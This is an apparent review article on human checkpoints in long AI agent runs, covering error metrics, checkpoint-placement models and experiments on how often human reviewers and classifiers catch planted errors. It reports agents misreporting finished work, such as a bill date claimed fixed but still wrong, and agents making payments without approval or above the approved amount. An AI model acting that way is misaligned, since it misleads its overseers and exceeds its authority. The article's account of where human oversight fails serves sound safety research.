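# Human checkpoints and error rates in long-running AI agent tasks: the evidence

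## What a human checkpoint is and how its effect can be measured

A human checkpoint is a point, fixed in advance, at which a person must or may inspect, correct, approve or stop the work of an AI agent. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling software tools and reading their results. Companies now give agents jobs that take hundreds of steps, in which one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Human checkpoints are a common precaution. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval during the run in 15 of 21 commercial agent systems. Organisations that add checkpoints hope to reduce errors, discover the remaining ones sooner, and keep agents in service longer. It is hard to establish whether checkpoints achieve this, partly because "checkpoint" covers several practices and "error rate"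 covers several quantities.

### One task in 210 steps

In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 106 office tasks in working copies of real business software. In one task, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had to approve an employee's expense claim in a personnel system, create a vendor, a bill and a payment in an accounting system, and log the finished job in a customer-management system. The $10,350 bill should have been dated 20 March 2026, but the agent entered 19 March. At step 124 it noted the wrong date in its log, planned a fix and opened the edit form, but it never checked whether the fix had worked. By step 165 it had paid the bill. It stopped at step 210 and reported that the bill was dated 20 March, although the date was still 19 March.

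No person took part in that run, but one could have at several points. A manager could have read the agent's plan before step 1. The accounting system could have held the payment until someone approved it. A bookkeeper could have reviewed the new bill once the accounting work reached an agreed stage. The agent could have asked for help at step 124. Someone could have compared the final records with the claim before closing the job.

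The harness would have to provide these stops. It is the program around the model that builds the model's context, runs its tools and controls when it halts. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), for model, harness, environment, and the user or institution that delegates the work. They argue that any measured result belongs to the whole system and cannot be credited to the model alone. The same applies to checkpoints, since two products built on the same model can stop at quite different points. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's official guidance for companies, notes that "agent" has no consensus definition and uses the word for systems that do some independent planning and action over multiple steps towards a user's goal.

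A long-running task is one whose outcome depends on keeping state, or recovering from mistakes, over many steps, hours or days. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a low chance of error at each step adds up over a long run, and that an agent that deletes a file or corrupts a setting must then continue in a damaged environment.

### Five forms of checkpoint

In plan approval, the agent writes out what it intends to do, and a person accepts, edits or rejects the plan before the agent acts. The reviewer sees the intended steps but no results. Devin, a commercial coding agent, stops for plan approval and has a separate review of the code it produces. IMDA suggests that for complex cases, editing the plan may be more productive than simply approving or rejecting it. Zhu and Cai write that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in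 a low-level call. In the expense claim, for example, a plan reading "create the bill, dated 20 March" would have been correct, so reviewing it would not have prevented the error.

A permission prompt holds up a single action, such as a command or a payment, until a person allows or refuses it. Products differ widely in what they show that person. Some of those that Wang and colleagues examined show little beyond a request to allow the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the raw command by default, and for file edits it shows a comparison of the old and new text. A few systems explain why the action is risky. The harness in *SemaClaw* (2026) gives the person the tool's name, the proposed arguments and a rationale. Some products prompt for every action, some only for actions that reach outside a sealed-off workspace, and some only for actions that match a list of dangerous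 patterns. IMDA recommends a checkpoint before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and when the agent behaves atypically. Many products have an "always allow" button, which removes the checkpoint for later actions of the same kind.

Scheduled review happens at an agreed milestone or time. The reviewer sees a half-finished product or a log of past actions, and can redirect the remaining work. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks in once it has outlined a literature review. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a variant in which the agent acts first and a person inspects the results before the agent commits them or continues. Reviews can also cover many runs at once. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs before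 they do harm, from "systemic" oversight, which uses data from many tasks and leads to retraining or redesign. A monthly audit of paid bills is useful, for example, but it comes too late to stop a mistaken payment made earlier in the month.

Escalation by the agent reverses the initiative: the agent stops and asks. Here the designers fix the rule in advance and leave the moment open. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a compact version, under which the agent escalates if

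p(success) < τ, or the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or cost > B,

where τ is a confidence threshold and B the amount the agent may spend alone. Ordinary software can test for a listed action or an exceeded budget. The confidence condition needs an estimate of the agent's own chance of success, which may be wrong in exactly the cases that matter. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) the request goes first to an orchestrator, a program that coordinates the agents, and the orchestrator decides whether to involve a person at all. The reviewer typically sees a question that the agent has framed, with whatever context came attached.

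Escalation also fails if the rule is out of date. In a worked example in *TRACE* (2026), an agent handled a supplier's invoice for $45,000. Under company policy, invoices above $25,000 had to go to the procurement department, but the agent's written procedure still had an older, higher threshold. The supplier's record carried a flag requiring procurement review, and the purchase order listed procurement approval as pending. Checking the flag was not part of the procedure, so the agent ignored both signals and continued processing the invoice.

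The last form is acceptance of the finished work. The reviewer sees the product and, usually, the agent's own account of it. For code, that may be a list of changes with test results. For the expense claim, the reviewer would have seen a confidently worded summary containing a false date, and would have had to open records in three systems to discover the error. Zhu and Cai observe that if the agent has already done something irreversible, asking the person afterwards only notifies them and no longer gives them control.

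Real deployments mix these forms. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement: a person directs and approves every step, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or observes and may audit afterwards.

### Two other things called checkpoints

In much of the technical literature, a checkpoint is a saved state. Zhuang and colleagues save one each time the model makes a decision, as a pair d = (c, s) of the agent's context c and the state s of its files. When a run gets stuck, the agent picks an earlier pair and resumes from there without human involvement. This restores the files in the agent's workspace but cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services, so it cannot reverse a payment. Saved states can still help a human reviewer, because rejecting a piece of work is less disruptive when the agent can return to the last good version.

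In benchmarks, a "checkpoint" is a grading check. In *SaaS-Bench* it is a condition on the final state, for instance that the bill exists with the right date. Each condition has a weight and is graded after the agent stops. The expense run earned 16 of 20 points. A higher "checkpoint score" is therefore not evidence about human review, and a gain from "checkpoint recovery" may have happened without a human reviewer.

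### What to count

An error rate needs a denominator, which can be actions or tasks. The per-step rate is the share of all actions that are wrong. The per-task rate is the share of all tasks that end with at least one error. A harmful-event rate counts only errors that do damage, such as a payment to the wrong party or a leaked file, per stated number of tasks or actions.

Suppose an agent processes 100 invoices, taking 200 steps on each. It takes 40 wrong steps, spread over 25 invoices. Two of these are payments to the wrong supplier, each on an invoice with no other error. The company then adds a permission prompt before every payment, and the reviewer catches and corrects both wrong payments but no other errors.

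| Measure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps carried out, per step | 40 of 20,000 (0.20%) | 38 of 20,000 (0.19%) |
| Invoices with an error | 25 of 100 (25%) | 23 of 100 (23%) |
| Wrong payments, per invoice | 2 of 100 (2%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |

One could truthfully report either that the prompt changed almost nothing or that it eliminated the harm. Published figures vary just as widely. Shi and colleagues tested several models in spring 2026, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score. In the same runs, it passed 43.9% of the weighted checks but completed only 3.8% of whole tasks.

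An error rate also depends on which cases are counted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions checked by an automatic classifier. Both percentages cover only sessions that the company's safety pipeline had already flagged, so neither is the rate for ordinary sessions. The comparison holds only if the pipeline flags both kinds of session in the same way.

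The catch rate is the share of errors present at a checkpoint that the reviewer notices and blocks or corrects. Measuring it requires knowing which errors the reviewer missed, and nobody knows that in ordinary work, so experimenters insert known errors, called seeded errors. Anthropic replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. That figure applies to blatantly dangerous commands in a coding tool, and the rate might be quite different for an error such as a bill dated one day early. A reviewer who refuses everything catches every error, so a catch rate also has to be reported with a count of false alarms.

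An escaped error is one that passes every checkpoint and reaches the final result or the outside world. Detection time is the time, or the number of steps, between when an error occurs and when someone notices it. Another run from *SaaS-Bench* shows why detection time should be measured separately. By step 259 of 398, the agent had created a customer in the accounting system under the name of a contact person, Elena Vasquez, instead of the company, Arcturus Digital, as the task required. No error message appeared, and the agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to the wrong record. At step 311, a balance report showed the expected $55,000 beside a label containing both names, and the agent marked the accounting work as done in its log. Only the grading after the run exposed the mistake. This was a silent failure, meaning that it raised no alarm and status displays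 still showed success. The customer record itself was worth 1 of 33 points, but the agent lost 10 points in total because other graded items depended on it. A person who had spotted the wrong name at step 260 would have had only one form to correct. A checkpoint can therefore be useful even if it doesn't change the number of initial errors, as long as it helps people find them sooner.

Survival can also be measured, either for a single run or for a whole deployment. Run survival is the probability that a run gets past a given step or time without failing. Researchers need to state how they treat runs that a reviewer halts, because a halt ends the run but may have prevented a failure. Deployment survival is whether the organisation still uses the agent system after a given period. The two measures can differ, because a company may drop a dependable agent if reviewing its work costs too much,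 or keep an unreliable one if staff quietly repair its output.

### From error to repair

Gaube and colleagues list preconditions for oversight in general: the relevant information is available, the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly, the overseer is able to act, and a workable intervention exists. For a checkpoint at a particular moment in a long run to improve the outcome, these become five conditions that must be met in sequence: the error exists when the person looks, it is visible in what the person sees, the person notices it, the repair is correct and takes effect, and the intervention doesn't add a new error.

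The first four links multiply. Suppose 80% of an agent's errors exist by the time of review, 70% of those are visible, the reviewer notices 60% of the visible ones, and 90% of the repairs work. The checkpoint then removes 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 30% of the errors, minus any that the reviewer introduces. These percentages are invented, but they show how a fairly attentive reviewer can leave most errors in place.

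A reviewer can catch an error only if it has already happened, so someone reading a plan cannot find a date that the agent will mistype a hundred steps later. The error must also be visible, which depends on what the harness displays. In the expense case, a prompt at the moment of payment might well have shown the correct payee and amount but not the bill date. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to assess the work while it is under way.

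People can be active at a checkpoint and still miss what is wrong. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs, yet never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their detection of defects varied substantially. The study therefore distinguishes between how well people think they oversee an agent, what they do to oversee it, and whether that oversight works.

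A reviewer's correct decision prevents an error only if the agent follows it. In *Bank-World* (2026), a set of simulated banking tasks, agents had to obtain approval for specific payments through a review queue. In one run, an agent running on Google's Gemini transferred $51,800 when the approved amount was $43,650. In other runs, agents paid without any approval. Instructing agents to wait for approval did not prevent these payments, but a harness that blocks any payment differing from the approved one would. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can also introduce inaccuracies and biases, such as when a reviewer changes a figure that was right.

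Different kinds of study test different links in the chain. An experiment that plants an error on the reviewer's screen ensures that the error exists and is visible, so it measures whether the reviewer notices it. Comparing finished work with and without human intervention measures the net effect of the whole chain, but if there is no measurable effect, the comparison can't show which link failed. Analyses of failed runs can show at which step an error entered and whether anything on display would have revealed it. Case studies show how long it took to detect unplanted errors in real use, when people may not have been looking for them.

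## What mathematical models predict about the number and placement of checkpoints

Mathematical models relate a reviewer's checks on individual pieces of an agent's work to the outcome of the whole run, which is what the organisation cares about. Given the agent's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate, they can be used to calculate the chance of an error-free run or the checkpoint spacing that costs least. The results depend heavily on assumptions about people, and modest changes in those assumptions can reverse the recommendations.

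### Compounding errors

Suppose an agent takes N steps and gets each one right with probability p, whatever happened before. If the run succeeds only when every step is right, the probabilities multiply:

P(success) = p^N.

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.98, independently of the other steps, it completes a run of N = 30 steps without an error about 55% of the time. Shi and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain the low completion rates in *SaaS-Bench*. They calculate that an agent with a 95% chance of passing each grading check would pass all of 12 independent checks only 54% of the time.

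Now let a person inspect the work after every k steps. A block of k steps contains at least one error with probability 1 − p^k. If the reviewer catches and repairs a flawed block with probability d, the block stays flawed with probability (1 − p^k)(1 − d). The run has N/k blocks, and all of them must end up sound:

P(success) = (1 − (1 − p^k)(1 − d))^(N/k).

With a checkpoint every 10 steps (k = 10), the 30-step run has three checkpoints. The agent completes 81.7% of 10-step blocks without error, so 18.3% are flawed. A reviewer who repairs 39% of flawed blocks (d = 0.39) leaves the other 61% unrepaired, or 11.2% of all blocks. Each block then has an 88.8% chance of being correct, and the chance that all three are correct is 70%. That chance is 60% at d = 0.136 and 95% at d = 0.9.

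The two lower catch rates come from experiments in other settings. The rate of 0.136 is the share of testers who refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's test, and 0.39 is roughly the share of silent programming defects that participants in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved. The values 0.9 and 0.98 are invented. The results illustrate the formula and are not forecasts for a real agent.

Changing the number of checkpoints while holding d fixed has a surprising effect:

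| Catch rate d | One check, at step 30 | Three checks | A check after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.136 | 61% | 60% | 59% |
| 0.39 | 72% | 70% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 95% | 94% |

Extra checkpoints make almost no difference, and having fewer is slightly better, because one successful catch repairs every error in a block and a longer block can contain more of them. This holds for any fixed probability d, between 0 and 1, of catching a faulty block. The success rate per step is a power mean of 1 and p, the chance that a step is correct, with exponent k, the number of steps per block. Power means rise with their exponent, so the success rate per step rises as blocks get longer.

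The case for several checkpoints therefore has to rest on factors the formula omits. A reviewer who faces 30 steps at once will probably miss a larger share of the errors than one who faces ten, so d is unlikely to stay fixed. Errors also go unchecked for longer when there are fewer checkpoints. An error at a random step goes unchecked for 4.5 steps on average with a check every ten steps, and for 14.5 steps with a single check at step 30. In the meantime, the agent may build on the error or take an irreversible action.

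### How the risk of failure changes during a run

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until something fails, allows the risk of failure to vary from step to step. Its central quantity is the hazard, the probability that a run that has survived so far fails at a given step. If steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the hazard is constant at 1 − p and the share of surviving runs falls exponentially. At p = 0.98, half the runs have failed after about 34 steps. Checks every ten steps with d = 0.39 extend this half-life to about 59 steps.

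In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that real agents have a roughly constant hazard, meaning that their chance of failing in the next minute stays about the same throughout a task. He reanalysed results that the research organisation METR had collected on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and measured each task's length by the time a person needs to do it. If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which was within the margin of error.

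In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the METR data, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^s).

Here λ sets the time scale and s sets the shape. The hazard is constant if s = 1 and falls over time if s is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of s for agents clustered around 0.6, all significantly below 1, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. With s = 0.6, about half of a task's total hazard falls in the first third of its length, which would favour early checkpoints.

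That inference is shaky, because a falling hazard can also arise from mixing tasks of different difficulty. Ord had already noted that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, failures on the hard ones come early and mostly easy ones remain. The average hazard then falls even though it is constant within every task, and an organisation would do better to check hard tasks more often than to check all tasks early. Results from *SaaS-Bench* suggest the opposite of Hamilton's. Every model that Shi and colleagues examined passed fewer of the grading checks for late stages of a task than for early ones. But early errors caused some of those late failures, so the results don't show that agents made more new mistakes towards the end.

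*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) avoids part of this problem by following individual runs step by step. It covers 84,540 runs by agents built on eight models, and adapts the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on self-control. At each of 20 steps, the agent could claim one marshmallow, which ended the run, or keep waiting. An agent that waited through all 20 steps received two. Agents claimed early, which counted as failure, in about one run in six.

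The researchers plotted Kaplan–Meier curves, which show the share of runs still going after each step, and fitted a regression for the hazard h at step t:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + βX.

Here α_t is the baseline risk at that step, and X describes the model and the experimental conditions. Telling the agent to act as a child multiplied its odds of failing by 8.65, compared with telling it to act as an adult. Requiring it to question itself before deciding raised those odds by about 10%.

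The language models differed in when they failed. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly constant risk of failure throughout the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to fail at the start, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one risky period early and another late. If agents doing real work differed in the same way, a single checkpoint schedule would not suit them all. Evenly spaced checks would suit agents with a constant risk, while agents that tend to fail early would need a check soon after the start.

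The experiment includes no human reviewers, so it cannot show how much a checkpoint lowers the hazard. The regression could include a term for human review, but these data cannot be used to estimate it. The failure studied, taking a marshmallow, is also unusual because it is a deliberate choice with an obvious result. An agent that enters a wrong date in an accounting system may never notice the mistake. All eight models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

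### Weighing the cost of checks against the cost of redoing work

The compounding formula treats checks and repairs as free. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, put a price on both. In their model an agent works in segments of k steps, and a perfect checker inspects each segment. If the segment contains an error, the agent returns to the last accepted state and redoes all k steps. With an error probability of ε per step, a segment needs (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average. Each attempt costs k steps of work plus a check, whose price c is expressed in steps. A task of n steps then has an expected cost of

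T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^(−k).

The best interval between checks balances the work of checking against the work of redoing steps after an error. When errors are rare and checks take little work, it is close to √(c/ε), where c is the work of one check, measured in steps, and ε is the chance of an error at each step. J. W. Young had derived this square-root rule for saving the state of ordinary computer programs. At ε = 0.02, a check that takes as much work as two steps should come about every 9 steps, and one that takes as much as eight steps should come about every 16. If the agent made errors a quarter as often, the 9-step interval would grow to about 19.

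A five-minute human review takes as long as 60 steps of an agent that takes five seconds per step. At ε = 0.02, the best interval between checks is then 32 steps, so a 30-step run should have no intermediate check. The calculation counts only the time spent checking and redoing work, not the harm an error can do, so the schedule would be the same for a run that drafts a memo and one that pays suppliers.

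Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, using a program as the checker. The model erred on 4.9% of steps. When a check was counted as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, the theory correctly predicted that checking every 4, 8 or 16 steps, respectively, would take the least total work of the intervals tested. In a separate set of 100 chains without checks, 51 succeeded, while the compounding formula had predicted 45%. These results are good evidence for the theory's calculation of total work when the checker is a program that makes no mistakes, but they are little evidence about human checkers, who do make mistakes.

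The same analysis also covers checkers that make mistakes. Each check multiplies the odds that accepted work is wrong by a/(1 − b), where a is the share of wrong work that the checker accepts and b is the share of correct work that it rejects. The odds fall only if the checker rejects a larger share of wrong work than of correct work. A reviewer who refused 13.6% of all requests at random would have a catch rate of 13.6% but would not change the odds.

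### "When Should Users Check?"

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) make the most complete attempt to build a placement model around human behaviour. They first watched eight people supervise three agents then on the market (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use). The five tasks were planning a trip, filling a grocery cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step on the first task but only checked at the end on the other four.

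Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. ChatGPT Agent let people take over at any moment, but six said this left them unsure when to look. The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's description of an action and the action itself. For instance, one log recorded a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

Participants mostly followed the same four steps. They compared the final screen with what they had wanted (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they went through the history from the beginning to find the first bad step (diagnosis). They then told the agent what to change (correction) and waited while it redid the work from that point (redo). All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction. In five trials, participants failed to identify an error. In three of these, all in Overcooked, they saw that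 the result was wrong but could not find the first mistake, partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

The model chooses checkpoints that minimise the expected time to a correct result. It assumes that:

- results are clearly right or wrong;
- the user doesn't know the task well and so reviews the steps in order;
- an uncorrected error spoils everything after it;
- once the user has confirmed a step, all earlier steps are correct.

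Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i and will next check it at step j. If all steps have the same success probability p and the same time costs, the expected time from i to the end of the task is

T[i, j] = t_confirm + p^(j−i)·V(j) + Σ p^(m−i−1)(1 − p)·[(m − i)·t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1)·t_redo + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over m from i + 1 to j, and V(x) is the shortest expected time from a verified step x to the end. The user always spends t_confirm on the check. With probability p^(j−i) every step since the last check was right, and only V(j) remains. Otherwise some step m was the first to go wrong. The user inspects m − i steps to find it, explains the correction, and waits while the agent redoes the steps from m to j. Those steps may go wrong again, so the calculation resumes from step m − 1.

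A computer finds the best checkpoint placement by starting at the last step, which always has a check, and moving backwards, working out the best next checkpoint for each earlier position. In the full version, each step can have its own success probability and times.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model in simulations of a 16-step image-editing task. When they made steps 6 to 9 less reliable, the checkpoints clustered there. When they varied the success rate of all steps, the schedule had a check after nearly every step for rates of 70% or below, but only one check, at the end, for a rate of 99%. They also compared the model's schedules with randomly placed checkpoints, simulating 5,000 runs for each schedule. Too much work had to be redone when there were very few checks, and confirmation took too long when there were very many. The model's schedule was slightly faster than the best random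 one, which had the same number of checkpoints. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing a suitable number, and exact placement added a little.

In the user evaluation, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent with fixed speed and accuracy. Simulating the agent kept lucky and unlucky runs from obscuring the comparison.

| Task | Steps | Success rate per step | Time to redo a step |
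|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds |

Each participant did every task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The two trials had different content but an error at the same position, and the researchers varied the order. A seventh trial had no error, so participants wouldn't expect one every time.

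Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 seconds with a single final check to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for Overcooked and 7.5% for image editing. The position of the error mattered more than the type of task. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation took 38% less time because users had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 users, 39 preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end.

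The experiment supports the claim that well-spaced checks save time when an agent makes an early mistake. It probably overstates the average saving, because both trials in each comparison contained an error. At the success rates in the table, about a third of runs would have no error, and in those runs the extra checks would only add time. More reliable agents would have more error-free runs.

The experiment also does not establish that intermediate checks lower error rates. In the model, users always recognise a wrong state at a checkpoint, so every task eventually ends correctly and only the time varies. The experiment recorded times and opinions, but not the share of errors caught or the number left in the finished work. Most participants (81%) agreed that intermediate checks reduced errors, but this was their impression, not a measured reduction. Five errors went undiscovered in the researchers'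 first study, which suggests that the assumption of perfect recognition is too generous.

### How the assumptions bias the predictions

The assumption that errors are independent is the easiest to fault. Zhao and colleagues found that error rates varied sharply from one point in their arithmetic chains to another, so a single rate did not fit the data. When error rates vary between tasks, the formula can underestimate success without checkpoints and overestimate the gain from adding them. Suppose an agent never errs on half its 30-step tasks and gets 96% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 98%, but 65% of its runs succeed without checkpoints, compared with 55% under the formula, because the errors are concentrated in half the tasks. Three checks with d = 0.39 raise success to 75%, a gain of about 10 percentage points, whereas the formula predicts a gain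 of 16.

One error can also make later errors in the same run more likely, as the misnamed customer did in *SaaS-Bench*. In that case the formula undervalues early checks, because it counts a run with one error and a run with ten as equally failed, although the second does more damage and takes longer to repair.

Reviewers may also tend to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each catch 39% of errors independently, 37% get past both. If they miss the same errors because both lack the same knowledge, 61% get past and the second review catches nothing new. Models that assume independent checks therefore overestimate the value of repeating them when misses overlap.

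Assuming perfect repair makes the prediction too high. In the formula, d is the probability that an error is both noticed and fixed. If a reviewer notices 90% of flawed blocks but only 70% of the repairs work, d is 0.63, and success in the 30-step example drops from 95% to 81%. The agent's attempt to correct the bill date in the expense claim is an example of a failed repair.

A reviewer can also damage work that was right. If that happens to a share e of sound blocks, the probability that a block ends up sound becomes

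p^k(1 − e) + (1 − p^k)d.

With d = 0.136 and ten-step blocks, the gain from checking disappears once e, the share of sound blocks the reviewer spoils, exceeds about 3%. The limit is this low because sound blocks outnumber flawed ones by more than four to one, which gives the reviewer many more chances to spoil a sound block than to fix a flawed one. At d = 0.9, the reviewer could spoil up to 20% of sound blocks before the gain disappeared.

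Assuming constant attention also makes the predictions too optimistic, and the bias grows with the number of checks. According to the website Hyrax, the catch rate in Anthropic's test fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If checking all 30 steps instead of three blocks lowered d from 0.39 to 0.2, the success rate would be 62% with thirty checks and 70% with three.

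In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated reviewer fatigue using 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of them risky enough to need approval or blocking. A program scored each action for risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first C reviews, then became less reliable by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25, reviewing every action missed 57% of the dangerous ones, while the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and missed 42% of the dangerous ones. With C = 50, full review missed 39%, and the best policy sent 72% of actions and missed 22%.

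Turan acknowledges that the optimum below full review follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulation, which had no human participants, adds only an estimate of the effect's size under its stated assumptions. The more reviews a person can handle before tiring, the more actions the agent should send for review.

Attention also depends on how much other work is waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI-produced drafts as they arrive. After r hours of review, the probability that a draft still contains an undetected error is

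p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr).

Here p0 is the error probability without review, p∞ is the part that no amount of review removes, and κ is the reviewer's skill. The implied catch rate is the reduction in error probability divided by p0, or (1 − p∞/p0)(1 − e^(−κr)). If a fifth of the errors are undetectable by review and ten minutes of review finds half of the rest, the catch rate is 40% after ten minutes and 23% after five. If a reviewer had to supervise twice as many runs in the same hours, success in the 30-step example would fall from 71% to 64%.

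Queues make the problem worse. The average wait contains the factor ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. This factor is 4 when ρ is 80% and 19 when it is 95%. Errors that reviewers miss come back later as repair work, which raises ρ further. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer minimising total costs would respond to congestion by letting more drafts through unchecked and spending less time on the rest. Adding checkpoints without adding reviewers can therefore lower the share of errors caught at every checkpoint.

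## Experiments on whether reviewers notice an agent's errors

In the compounding model, success depended far more on the reviewer's catch rate than on the number of checks. Two experiments from 2026 measured catch rates by planting errors in the work of coding agents. One tested whether people would stop a dangerous command, and the other whether they would find a fault in code that had already passed its checks. Several smaller experiments compared different kinds of checkpoint.

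### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

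The company compared the testers with auto mode, a classifier that checks each of the agent's actions in place of a person. It is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). The margin of error on the testers' figure is about two percentage points either way.

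Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%). On this test, that is about half a percentage point more than the classifier stopped alone (89.0%) and 76 points more than the tester stopped alone.

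The gain is small partly because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If the misses had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of those 116.

Those six catches would also require about 52,650 human decisions, or nearly 8,800 per catch, if each session contained 50 prompts. The testers met the dangerous command in a stream of routine prompts. If the classifier handled the routine actions and passed on only a few doubtful ones, people might look at each more carefully and might catch more, but Anthropic did not test that arrangement.

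The human catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a loss of attention, especially as the classifier's rate stayed flat, but the testers who had seen that many prompts before the dangerous one may have been those who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt, or how many testers had already seen 50 prompts by then. Placing the dangerous prompt at a random position in each session, and publishing the results by position, would show which explanation is right.

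There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made the classifier the default. Testers may have been less careful because a bad command could not touch their own files or their employer's systems, but people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual, so it is hard to say in which direction the setting biased the human figure. Each session contained a single, obvious danger, so the result may not apply to subtler errors.

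The most serious gap is that Anthropic did not report a false-alarm rate, meaning how often the testers or the classifier refused safe commands during the experiment. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work, so a 5% catch rate late in a session may be barely better than random refusal. The classifier's 89% catch rate has the same problem, because a classifier that also blocked most safe commands would be useless. A difference as large as 13.6% against 89% would probably persist in a more realistic setting, but without false-alarm rates we can't tell from it how much better the classifier distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure by hand.

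### Faults in code that had passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In every task, a coding agent wrote a function to a written list of requirements, and the participant could read the code, edit it, run it on examples or question the agent. Participants could hand in the code only after it passed a set of automatic checks. The researchers told them at the start that these checks covered only basic functionality.

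Each round contained one task of each kind:

- In the no-defect condition, the agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- In the silent-defect condition, the code broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input, but still passed the checks.
- In the blatant-defect condition, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The rate also rose with skill, from 17% among the six beginners to 39% among the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% among the seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

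Participants' confidence gave almost no indication of whether they had left a defect unresolved. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 when they resolved the defect and 3.5 when they did not. An organisation would therefore learn more by asking reviewers what they checked than by asking whether they are sure.

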